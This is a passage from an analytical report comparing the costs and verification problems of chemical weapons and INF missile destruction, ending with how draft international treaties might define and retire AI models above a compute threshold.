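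Some of the equipment went to waste. Managers at Blue Grass gave up on supercritical water oxidation in August 2020, and by the end of 2022 they were offering the equipment to interested groups. In the 1990s the Army planned to spend $17.7 million on incinerators for pallets and used filters at four future plants, although it was already finding other ways to dispose of that waste. Army officials said that removing the incinerators from the permit applications would significantly delay the permits, so buying them could cost less than the delay even if they might never be needed.

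Emergency preparedness costs grew fastest in percentage terms. In 1988 the Army expected to spend $114 million on sirens, protective equipment and planning for communities near the weapons. By 1997 the estimate was $1.03 billion. Hinton blamed a ten-year delay in the destruction schedule and poor financial management, and added that some communities still lacked warning systems and decontamination units after nine years. Emergency preparedness was only about a twelfth of the whole estimate at the time, so managing it better would have reduced the total only slightly.

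The programme also had to pay for closing the plants. At the end of 2022, Pueblo and Blue Grass had destroyed 87 per cent of their agent, and the programme had spent 78 per cent of its expected total. That left about $3.1 billion for a few more months of destruction and several years of clearing up. Crews have to decontaminate and demolish every building where agent was handled, dispose of the waste and close out the environmental permits. The contractors could earn up to $55 million extra for closing early. Under the latest schedule, in PEO ACWA's *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026), closure is due to end in the 2028 fiscal year, about five years after the last rocket was destroyed.

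The total cost depended mostly on how many plants there were and how long each one stood, and the Army did not fully control either. In 1997 GAO reported that combining sites could save as much as $2.6 billion in construction and operating costs, about a fifth of the estimate, before subtracting the cost of transport and extra emergency planning. The Pentagon advised against combining sites because moving the weapons would be dangerous and the public opposed it.

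### Cost per tonne

The Pentagon counts agent in US tons of 907 kilograms. Converted to tonnes, and with costs in then-year dollars, its figures give:

| Sites | Estimated cost | Agent (tonnes) | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven sites in the main programme | $24.4 billion | 26,363 | $0.9 million |
| Pueblo | $6.9 billion | 2,371 | $2.9 million |
| Blue Grass | $7.4 billion | 475 | $15.6 million |
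| All nine | $38.7 billion | 29,209 | $1.3 million |

The tonnage is a little above what the United States declared under the convention, probably because the Army had started burning weapons at Johnston Atoll in 1990. The cost of the seven sites includes some work outside the stockpile, so their true cost per tonne was somewhat lower.

Blue Grass cost more than Pueblo in total, although it had a fifth of the agent and about an eighth of the munitions. The cost per munition was about $73,000 at Blue Grass and $8,800 at Pueblo. The work at Blue Grass was harder because the plant handled two nerve agents as well as mustard agent, and much of the agent was in rockets. But a plant needs most of the same blast-proof rooms, filters, laboratory equipment, permits and trained crew to open one nerve agent rocket safely as it does to open 50,000. Cost per tonne is therefore a poor way to predict what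 a small stockpile will cost, though it is a fair way to compare countries.

In 1997 the Army estimated that dealing with chemical material outside the stockpile would cost $15.2 billion, more than its estimate for the stockpile itself. Buried material accounted for $14.5 billion of this, though the Army had only vague information about how much was buried. The convention lets members leave weapons in the ground if they buried them before 1977, so the United States did not have to spend this money by any treaty deadline.

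### The owner pays, in principle

Article IV of the convention requires each possessor state to pay for destroying its own chemical weapons and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for the OPCW's checks on their storage and destruction. A country that abandoned chemical weapons abroad must pay to destroy them, so Japan pays for the work in China.

The rule is fair to countries that never built chemical weapons. It also gives an owner a small reason to hurry, because it must pay for inspectors for every extra year of operation. Possessor states were slow to reimburse the OPCW in its early years, which contributed to a shortage of money that forced it to cut back inspections around 2001.

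Russia was the biggest exception to the rule that each country pays to destroy its own chemical weapons. It accepted that obligation in 1997 but could not afford it, so the richer countries that worried most about its weapons helped pay. The United States contributed through Cooperative Threat Reduction, which Congress created in 1991 to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* traces the programme partly to the working relationships that American and Soviet officers formed during the missile inspections.

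The main American project was the plant at Shchuch'ye, where Russia kept about 5,500 tonnes of nerve agent in nearly two million shells and missile warheads. Many of the shells were small enough for a thief to carry, so the United States had its own reason to want them destroyed. It spent about $1 billion there, or a little under $200,000 per tonne. This was only part of the plant's cost, since Russia and other donors paid for other buildings, power lines and roads, and Russia ran the plant. Congress refused to fund construction in the 2000 and 2001 fiscal years. It later approved the money on conditions, including that Russia contribute at least $25 million a year and give a full account of its stockpile.

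Germany was the other large donor and helped to equip plants at Gorny, Kambarka and Pochep. Foreign help of all kinds was probably worth between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. In 2005 the Russian government estimated the cost of its whole programme at about 160 billion roubles, then worth roughly $5.6 billion, and it almost certainly spent more by the time it finished in 2017. So Russia paid for most of the work, but foreign donors paid a large share in the early years, when the money made the most difference.

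By the 2005 estimate, destroying a tonne of chemical agent cost Russia about $140,000, around a tenth of the American average. The comparison is unreliable because Russian wages were much lower, the exchange rate distorts the result, and the estimate was made 12 years before Russia finished. But these factors don't easily explain such a large gap, and permits and lawsuits delayed Russia's plants for fewer years.

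Syria paid even less of its own bill. In September 2013 President Assad told Fox News that destroying the weapons would cost about $1 billion and suggested that the United States might pay. His government then told the OPCW that it could not afford the work. Other governments put about €50 million into an OPCW trust fund for it, but much of the help came in kind, as ships, crews and places to destroy the chemicals. Because ordinary military budgets covered so much of this help, a cost per tonne for Syria would mean very little.

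Albania had only 16 tonnes of chemical agent, but it did not pay for its own destruction plant. The United States set aside an initial $20 million for the plant in 2004, or $1.25 million a tonne.

Strictly speaking, foreign aid did not break the rule that the owner pays, because the owner remained responsible if the donors pulled out. There is little sign that anyone built chemical weapons in the hope of selling them back, although bending the rule could lead a government to expect payment for giving up weapons it should never have had. Insisting on the rule would have left the shells at Shchuch'ye in their sheds for longer. The donors paid when they feared a stockpile more than its owner did, which is also why nobody offered to help the United States.

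### What the missiles cost

Each side paid to scrap its own missiles under the INF Treaty, and the host country provided visiting inspectors with food, lodging and transport. In the United States, the army, the air force and the new inspection agency each covered part of the cost from their own budgets, so the total is much harder to estimate than the cost of the chemical programme.

The elimination itself must have been cheap, since crews used simple methods on existing military sites and had no plant to build.

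Inspection cost more. The first estimates of the On-Site Inspection Agency's staff were as high as 400 people. If each cost $100,000 a year including travel and support, which is only a guess, the agency would have spent $40 million a year. Over the three years of elimination, that comes to $120 million, or about $45,000 for each of the 2,692 missiles.

Inspectors spent much of their time watching factory gates rather than the destruction of missiles. Under portal monitoring, each side kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants to check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. The Soviet inspectors lived at Magna, in Utah, and the Americans at Votkinsk, near the Urals. The Americans had the harder job because the Votkinsk plant was still allowed to make the SS-25, a long-range missile slightly larger than the banned SS-20, and they had to make sure that no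 SS-25 canister held an SS-20. The agency hired contractors to supply the site and provide some of the staff.

According to the On-Site Inspection Agency, each team had up to 30 inspectors. The monitoring lasted 13 years, so a full team at Votkinsk would have used up to 390 years of working time:

30 inspectors × 13 years = 390 inspector-years

By comparison, the agency lists 137 inspections of Soviet eliminations, each by a team of at most 20 people. If every trip took two weeks, they took about 100 inspector-years in total. Both figures are upper limits, but the difference is large enough to show that confirming one factory was not making new missiles took far more labour than confirming the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 old ones.

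The missiles themselves were the most expensive item. The United States began stationing Pershing IIs and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe only at the end of 1983 and had scrapped all 677 by May 1991. Developing and buying them had cost several billion dollars, or several million per missile. Many of the SS-20s were also fairly new.

Only part of this money should count as a cost of the treaty, because it had already been spent by 1987 and keeping the missiles would not have brought it back. The owners gave up the missiles' remaining service. If a missile was built to last 20 years and its owner scrapped it after five, the owner lost three-quarters of the missile's useful life, less the value of the guidance parts and warhead material it could reuse. The owner also stopped paying for the crews, guards and bases the missile would have needed for the other 15 years. For a government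 that thought the missiles made it no safer once the other side had matched them, the net cost might even have been negative.

### Destroying, checking and doing without

Retiring a weapon involves three burdens: destroying it, checking that it is gone, and doing without it afterwards. The two treaties divided these burdens very differently.

Destroying the weapons accounted for most of the cost of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2011 the OPCW's entire budget was about €75 million (roughly $100 million), which also had to cover inspections of ordinary chemical factories. For that fiscal year, the Pentagon had asked for $1,467 million to destroy American weapons alone, not counting construction. The United States lost almost no military capability by giving up the weapons, because its military already regarded most of them as obsolete. The budget request listed the avoided cost of storing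 them as a benefit of the programme.

Under the INF Treaty, destroying the missiles was the smallest burden, verification was a larger one, and giving up the weapons was the largest. A treaty to retire AI models would probably be closer to this pattern, since files are easy to delete and people are using the models. But how much an owner loses by giving something up depends on what can replace it. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up these ground-launched missiles while keeping thousands of others on submarines, ships and aircraft that could reach many of the same targets. It is unlikely that they would have agreed as readily to scrap weapons for which they had no substitute.

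## Weapons left off the lists and weapons built afterwards

An inspector sent to confirm the destruction of a declared missile knows where it is, what it looks like and when a crew will cut it up. To confirm that the owner has no other missiles, the inspector would have to search every place that could hold one. Inspectors can finish checking a list, but a search for undeclared missiles has no definite end, because inspectors who find nothing may have looked in the wrong places.

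Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the scale of what is hidden. Suppose that N sites could hold forbidden weapons, that k of them do, and that inspectors visit n sites at random. Their chance of finding at least one hidden store is roughly:

chance ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With 100 possible sites and 20 visits, the chance of finding at least one hidden store is 20 per cent if there is one, 67 per cent if there are five, and 99 per cent if there are 20. This assumes that inspectors recognise whatever is there and that the owner cannot move it while they are on their way. Inspectors are therefore likely to catch a big secret programme and miss a small one, though good intelligence about where to look would improve their odds. A few hidden missiles would have made little difference to the balance in Europe, whereas a few shells of nerve agent can kill a crowd. A hidden AI model would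 be worse still, since one copy is enough to make any number of others.

### What each treaty allowed beyond the lists

The United States and the Soviet Union had watched each other's missile forces from space long before 1987. Arms control treaties call satellites, radars and listening stations "national technical means", and the INF Treaty forbade each side from interfering with the other's. The treaty allowed the SS-25, a long-range missile that travelled on a truck much like the SS-20's and was kept in garages with sliding roofs. For the treaty's first three years, the United States could ask the crews at an SS-25 base, up to six times a year, to open the roofs and park the launchers outside. The crews had six hours to do so and then had to leave everything in view for 12 hours.

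On the ground, each side had a quota of short-notice inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) gives it as 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five:

(3 × 20) + (5 × 15) + (5 × 10) = 185 inspections per side

INF Treaty inspections could take place only at sites designated under the treaty, so a government that wanted to hide a missile had an obvious reason to keep it elsewhere.

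Portal monitoring, the permanent watch on factory gates at Magna and Votkinsk, covered new production. The Hercules plant at Magna had made the Pershing II, and the Votkinsk plant had been off limits to foreigners, according to The Moscow Times. The inspectors, up to 30 at each plant, checked only vehicles long enough to carry a banned missile.

At Votkinsk this was not enough, because the plant shipped SS-25s in sealed canisters, and one stage of the SS-25 looked from the outside like a stage of the SS-20. The Americans could choose up to eight canisters a year for the plant to open. From 1990 they also had an X-ray machine, big enough for a railway wagon, that showed the size of the stage inside. INF inspections ended in 2001, though the Americans stayed on at Votkinsk under START, a later treaty on long-range missiles.

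Portal monitoring gave each side steady evidence only that one factory was not making one kind of missile. The 9M729, the cruise missile over which the treaty later collapsed, came from a design bureau in Yekaterinburg, where the United States had no monitors.

American negotiators at first wanted the right to inspect anywhere. When the Soviet side began to accept the idea in 1987, officials in Washington realised that Soviet inspectors could then ask to see any American weapons plant or intelligence site, and the United States withdrew the proposal. Similarly, in the chemical talks, the American draft of 1984 would have allowed inspections anywhere at short notice, but the United States later argued for something weaker.

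The result was the challenge inspection, which lets any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope. The timetable below comes from the treaty text in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

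| Hours after inspectors reach the country | Latest point for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The state learns which site they want to see |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | The state accepts the requested boundary or proposes another |
| 36 | Inspectors are at the site and can watch the exits |
| 108 | Inspectors get inside |

A state that used all the time available could therefore keep inspectors out for five days after learning where they were going. After admitting them, it could cover equipment with shrouds, log off its computers, let them enter only a random selection of buildings, and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. In return, it would have to make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything it had covered was not being used to violate the treaty.

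These compromises are tolerable for a chemical site. Five days may be long enough to move some drums, but inspectors can take soil and air samples outside the boundary while they wait, and nerve agent is hard to remove from a building. People leaving the site, and their private cars, are also exempt from inspection. This matters little when the evidence is a reactor vessel, but an employee could carry a model's weights out on a small drive.

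No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor did any state request the convention's other special procedure, an investigation of alleged use. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but never requested a challenge inspection. Some officials and analysts worried that the procedure would lose all credibility if nobody used it.

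The most likely reason for the reluctance is the risk to the accuser. It must name a place and explain its suspicions, which may expose a source, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused will claim to be cleared. Members have also done little to make an inspection easy. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies its teams could use.

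Members have instead asked the OPCW for missions tailored to each case, in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Britain and Germany. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition that bombed three sites after the April 2018 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma should have requested a challenge inspection. An inspection would have been a better way than bombing to find out what was in the buildings, but the Executive Council's decision of September 2013 already let inspectors visit any Syrian site that a member named, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. Inspectors in Syria mainly lacked safe roads, honest answers and knowledge of where to go, and a challenge inspection would not have supplied those.

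### Missiles and mustard shells that surfaced after governments fell

In March 1990, a few months after communist governments across Eastern Europe lost power, East Germany disclosed that it owned 24 SS-23s, a type of missile that Soviet crews had just finished blowing up under the INF Treaty. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too, bringing the total to 72. The Soviet Union had listed and destroyed 239, so the unlisted missiles came to almost a third of that number.

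The Soviet government said that it had handed the missiles over before it signed the treaty, and that they belonged to its allies. The treaty bound only the two superpowers, so this defence was reasonable on paper. American officials replied that Soviet negotiators had not mentioned the transfers during the talks, and accused them of bad faith. They also wanted to know whether the Soviet Union had kept nuclear warheads ready for the missiles. West Germany also owned missiles that the treaty did not cover, 72 Pershing IAs, but they were public knowledge, and Chancellor Kohl had publicly promised in 1987 to scrap them.

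American inspectors had not found the SS-23s because they had no right to search East German army bases. The new governments had little use for the missiles. Bulgaria destroyed the last ones in 2002 with American help.

Libya also left weapons off its list. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his chemical weapons programme in December 2003. American and British experts helped with the work, and many people at the time held it up as a model of honest disarmament. Libya's 2004 declaration listed about 25 tonnes of mustard agent in bulk containers. In late 2011, after rebels had overthrown and killed Gaddafi, the new authorities declared a further store, which included more than 500 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. OPCW inspectors confirmed the new declaration in January 2012.

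The hidden shells held little more than a tonne of agent, so the 2004 declaration was nearly complete by weight. But it left out mustard agent that was already loaded into ammunition and ready to fire.

### Syria's declaration

Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities the government declared and of all the declared chemicals that left the country by ship in 2014. The declaration "still cannot be considered as accurate and complete", according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its 152nd monthly report on the subject.

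From 2014, an OPCW team compared what Syria had declared with samples, documents and interviews, and found that they did not match. For example, the team found traces of nerve agent in samples from places where Syria had declared none. It eventually listed 26 problems, 19 of which were still open in May 2026. They involved potentially large quantities of agent and munitions. Careful checking of the declared programme could thus show that something was missing, but not where it was.

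Chemical attacks continued in Syria, and in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint UN and OPCW investigation blamed the Syrian government, partly because impurities in the sarin matched samples the OPCW had kept of a key ingredient from Syria's declared stock. (The same investigation blamed Islamic State for attacks with mustard agent.) Syria denied responsibility. Russia rejected the investigators' methods and, in November 2017, vetoed an extension of their mandate in the Security Council.

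In June 2018 OPCW members voted to set up their own team to identify the perpetrators. Its first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, say where it had made and stored those used at Ltamenah, and resolve the problems with its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of its rights and privileges, a penalty members had never seriously considered for the United States or Russia when they missed their deadlines.

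Members thus treated hiding and using weapons as far worse than destroying them late, which seems right. But the suspension did not lead to the discovery of any hidden bombs, which came only after rebels drove Assad from power in December 2024.

The new government invited the inspectors back, and they have been visiting suspected sites since March 2025. The OPCW has information on more than 100 places that may have been part of the programme, beyond the 26 that Assad's government declared. By late May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations, interviewed former weapons specialists and taken 19 samples. Some came from decaying buried barrels that contained two different chemical warfare agents. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) announced that it was starting again with a complete inventory of sites, equipment and munitions.

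The search has been difficult even with a willing host. The inspectors left the country on 17 March 2026 because of the war in the region, and returned after security improved. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after the authorities had reported them to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Israel had bombed suspected chemical sites after Assad fell, to keep the contents away from extremists. The bombing may well have destroyed weapons, but nobody had counted them first, and it also destroyed evidence that inspectors could have used.

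In May 2026, the teams found what the OPCW called "dozens of undeclared chemical munitions" at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal and central areas, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, put the number at more than 70 rockets and bombs and said there were also ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Some of the rockets were the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

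Fadel Abdulghany, of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, writes in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* that the OPCW had confirmed that the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. The OPCW's report does not use those words. It describes what the teams found and says that analysis of the chemicals was still under way. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving the Ghouta type of rocket off the list. According to UN News, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly and had "long ago compromised itself", but that complaint does not explain how the rockets got there.

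In June, Syria added to its declaration another production facility, a newly found chemical used to make nerve agents, the empty munitions, and two storage sites, at Al-Qutayfah and Homs. In July, the Executive Council approved a destruction plan. In August, a team checked that the stores matched the new declaration and verified "the irreversible destruction of 42 aerial bombs". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, gave this account to the Security Council in September, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Before August, the OPCW had last verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions in 2014.

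Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) explains that the bombs were Category 3 weapons, meaning unfilled munitions and equipment. Three months were enough to get from discovery to destruction because crews can crush or cut an empty bomb, much as INF crews cut up launchers, whereas filled weapons and nerve agent ingredients would need chemical treatment. The American representative told the same meeting that inspectors were in Syria to verify the destruction of empty rockets as well as bombs.

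On 23 November 2026 Raed al-Saleh, Syria's minister for emergencies, told the OPCW's annual conference that Syria had destroyed the "first chemical missile" from the inherited stockpile under the OPCW's supervision. *Al-Saleh* (Attal, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency, gives no date for the destruction and does not describe the weapon. Arabic normally uses one word for both rockets and missiles, so this was quite possibly one of the rockets that inspectors had gone to see in September. *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026), a longer article from the same agency, adds that the minister presented a symbolic piece of the weapon to the delegates. His claim is credible, given what the OPCW had already verified, but outsiders can learn little from it about how much of the stockpile remains.

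The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, although the OPCW had reported in May that Syria had completed none of the measures the Council had demanded. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all of them first, but in November 2025 the Conference allowed the Council to take "any progress made" into account, and declared that this set no precedent. Members were in effect rewarding cooperation and no longer requiring completeness. They may have had little choice. According to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Katoub told an interviewer that he did not believe Syria would ever manage "a 100-percent accurate declaration", although his government had by then handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

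The search has also become expensive. By May 2026 governments had given or pledged €64.3 million to the OPCW's fund for its missions in Syria, compared with a little over €48 million for its fund to destroy the declared chemicals in 2013 and 2014. The second figure understates the cost of the destruction, because much of the help came as ships and crews. But that spending ended once the chemicals were gone, and the search is still going on. In August the OPCW reported that the missions fund now covered its expected costs in Syria for 2026 and 2027, according to the American representative in the United Nations transcript.

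### The poisonings of 2018 and 2020

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017. On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the English city of Salisbury, but both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after her partner gave her a perfume bottle he had found, which contained nerve agent. In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, fell ill on a flight from Siberia and was in a coma when an air ambulance took him to Berlin.

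Britain and Germany each asked the OPCW for help. Its teams collected their own samples and sent them to independent laboratories. In the British case, the laboratories confirmed British scientists' finding of a very pure nerve agent. Britain identified it as a Novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet chemists had developed late in the Cold War. The OPCW also established that the same chemical had killed Sturgess, though it could not determine whether the chemical came from the same batch. The laboratories found signs of a closely related agent in Navalny's blood and urine. That agent was not on the convention's lists, even after members had added Novichoks to them.

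The OPCW did not say in either case where the agent came from or who had used it. Western governments relied on other evidence when they blamed Russia. In the Skripal case, British police traced the movements of the men charged with the attack, who are alleged to be Russian military intelligence officers. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack.

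Russia denies involvement in both cases. It says that it destroyed all its chemical weapons under international supervision, that it never had a programme called Novichok, and that other countries know how to make such agents. Several Western laboratories have indeed studied them, so identifying the chemical does not settle who made it. The travel records and camera footage are much harder to explain away. In October 2021, 45 states used the convention's formal procedure to question Russia about Navalny. Russia answered with questions of its own, and no state then requested a challenge inspection.

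If the Western account is right, the poisonings show that Russia kept some undeclared agent or the ability to make it, but not that it hid a military stockpile. The perfume bottle held a few grams, which a competent laboratory could have made after 2017. Inspecting the 40,000 tonnes of declared agent could not have ruled that out.

### The 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American officials first told Congress about the suspicious missile in 2011 and raised it with Russia in 2013. By then nobody had carried out an INF inspection for more than a decade. The American case relied on national technical means, and the details were secret.

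The INF Treaty let each side test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either test might look lawful alone, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

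Russia said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it invited foreign officials to see the launcher and canister. The United States did not attend, arguing that looking at a canister cannot show how far a missile flies. Russia's most serious accusation against the United States was that the launchers at the American missile defence site in Romania were forbidden ground launchers, because warships use the same type to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the Romanian version could fire only defensive interceptors.

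The American charge was better supported than the Russian one. Classified briefings persuaded the NATO allies, several of which had strong reasons to want the treaty to survive. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, but that figure is far above the range Russia admitted. The Russian complaint about Romania also had some basis. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States flew a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a land-based launcher of the same family as those in Romania.

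The INF Treaty had a forum for such disputes, the Special Verification Commission, where the two sides could question each other. This had been enough to deal with canisters that were 20 inches too short, when both governments wanted the treaty. The commission could not settle an accusation that one side flatly denied and the other would not fully document.

Both sides also had reasons to leave the INF Treaty. It bound only the United States and the Soviet Union's successors, while China and other countries in Asia were free to build the missiles it banned. In February 2007 Putin said the treaty no longer served Russia's interests. By 2019 many American officials thought it no longer served American interests in the Pacific.

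The United States gave six months' notice in February 2019 and left the INF Treaty on 2 August. Putin promised that Russia would not be the first to station missiles banned by the treaty in any region. NATO dismissed the offer because it believed Russia already had 9M729s in service. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this moratorium, citing American launchers sent to the Philippines and plans to station missiles in Germany. Russia had already fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. Ukrainian intelligence said it came from Kapustin Yar, the range where Lajoie's team had watched a crew blow up an SS-20.

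### What the destruction achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union spent three years destroying their missiles under the INF Treaty, and the United States and Russia now have such missiles again. But when the United States announced its withdrawal, Western officials thought that Russia had about 100 9M729s, far fewer than the 1,846 missiles the Soviet Union had scrapped. For a quarter of a century, neither side had a force of this kind facing the other in Europe. The collapse of the Soviet Union deserves some of the credit, since it would probably have shrunk the force anyway, but without the treaty Russia would have inherited hundreds of SS-20s with years of service left.

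Destruction also slowed the return to land-based missiles, but less than one might hope. Neither side rebuilt its old missiles. Both had kept their engineers and missile industries, and the treaty did not cover missiles on ships. The Tomahawk already existed, so the US Army received its first land-based launcher for it a little over three years after the treaty ended. Western analysts think the 9M729 is also related to a naval missile. The exemption for ships made the treaty easier to sign in 1987, but it later helped both countries field land-based missiles again sooner.

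The chemical weapons ban has held up better than the INF Treaty. No member has openly rebuilt a stockpile, and even the governments accused of using chemical weapons deny it, whereas Russia publicly announces its new missiles. This must be partly because generals had stopped wanting chemical weapons but still find medium-range missiles very useful.

In Syria, the incomplete destruction probably still saved lives. After 2014 Assad's forces relied mostly on chlorine, which is much less deadly than sarin, and none of their later attacks killed nearly as many people as Ghouta. This doesn't prove that the destruction saved lives, since an attack's toll also depends on the weather and the time of day. But some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals had been gone for ten years when the government collapsed in December 2024 and its soldiers abandoned bases where those chemicals could otherwise have been stored.

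## What retiring a trained AI model would involve, step by step

Two draft treaties cover AI models that already exist. Miotti's would ban anyone from possessing or using a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets the same cap for new training but would let existing models keep running and limit only how much further anyone could train them. Neither draft explains how to retire a model, so the missile and chemical weapons treaties are the best available guide to the steps involved.

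### The reasons behind each draft

Miotti's list of forbidden acts includes "transfer, possession and use", much like the list in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Miotti names as one of the draft's sources. Miotti does not argue for the possession ban at length, but the case for it is simple. Someone can misuse an old model as well as a new one, and a ban on possession removes the head start of the countries that trained first. It also applies the cap to models that already exist. Miotti expects the parties to meet at least once a year and to lower the cap over time, because better methods will get more out of the same compute. Each reduction would make another group of models already in use illegal. Owners would therefore have to retire models repeatedly, whereas the missile and chemical treaties gave weapons owners a list to work through once.

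Governments could enforce the ban on companies by ordering them to close their services, but they could not find every copy of an open-weight model on a private computer. A government that suspected its rivals of keeping copies would be tempted to keep one too. The closest thing to a procedure in Miotti's draft is a duty to prepare for emergencies, for example by being able to cut off a dangerous model's API, the interface through which other programs use it. Cutting off API access would by itself stop most people from using the largest models, so the ban would achieve something even if some copies survived.

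Scher and colleagues treat any training of a model made before the agreement as "post-training" and limit each run to 10^23 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the limit is roughly 3 per cent of the original training compute. By 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the *Summary* (2026) of the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. For those models the limit would be less than 1 per cent. The draft requires certified destruction only for chips. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction and a certificate records it, and nobody may salvage parts without permission.

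Scher and colleagues give two reasons for letting old models run, besides the difficulty of recalling open-weight ones. People have good uses for old models, so being allowed to keep using them under supervision would give countries a reason to join. Verifying that nobody is training a new model is also much easier than verifying that an old one is doing nothing dangerous. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that restraint would be politically and economically easier for governments if people could keep the AI they already use.

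Scher and colleagues based this on the models of August 2025, which did not obviously seem able to do much towards creating superintelligence just by running. MIRI kept the same thresholds when it restated the draft in May 2026. Barnett also assumed that governments could safely let existing systems run, but counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help develop a harmful successor, and warns that companies are racing to automate AI research. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, so negotiators would have to reassess them before grandfathering any.

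Grandfathering could also put off countries that started late, because it could look like a way to keep the leaders ahead. One of the 43 works reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Scher and colleagues would let other members run AI chips under supervision, which would weaken that objection but not remove it.

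### Defining the model

An INF inspector could identify an SS-20 missile by measuring it, but a model has no fixed dimensions, and its owner will usually have several versions of it. The finished weights are the obvious thing to list. Engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished weights, so that they can restart training after a fault. Compressed copies store each weight with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy but can shrink the file to a quarter of its size. Other models may also derive from the original, if someone trained its weights further or used its answers to train a smaller model.

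Compressed copies, the simplest case, do much the same work as the original, so a treaty would have to treat them as the same item, just as a missile was still a missile inside its canister. Inspectors could recognise identical copies by their hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so to recognise altered copies, including compressed ones, inspectors would need to compare how the models behave.

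For checkpoints, the INF Treaty offers a useful precedent. It counted the longest stage of a dismantled missile as a complete missile, which stopped an owner from keeping missiles in pieces. Negotiators could similarly count a checkpoint as a complete model if the training up to that point had exceeded the cap. For DeepSeek-V3, the line would fall a third of the way through:

10^24 ÷ (3 × 10^24) = 1/3

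The owner would have to delete every checkpoint from the last two-thirds of the run and could keep the earlier ones. The post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft would then bar the owner from completing the training from an earlier checkpoint in one run. But the limit applies to each run, so the text would also need to specify whether successive runs count together toward it.

Derived models are harder to classify. If someone trains existing weights further, it is reasonable to add the new compute to the old. But a small model trained on a large one's answers may have used very little compute of its own. The Chemical Weapons Convention counted binary weapons by the agent they could produce, and the equivalent would be to add the large model's training compute to the small one's. Applied strictly, that rule would cover far too many models, because text written by earlier models is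 now all over the internet and new models learn from it. Negotiators would have to limit the rule, perhaps to deliberate copying, and any limit would leave some capable models permitted.

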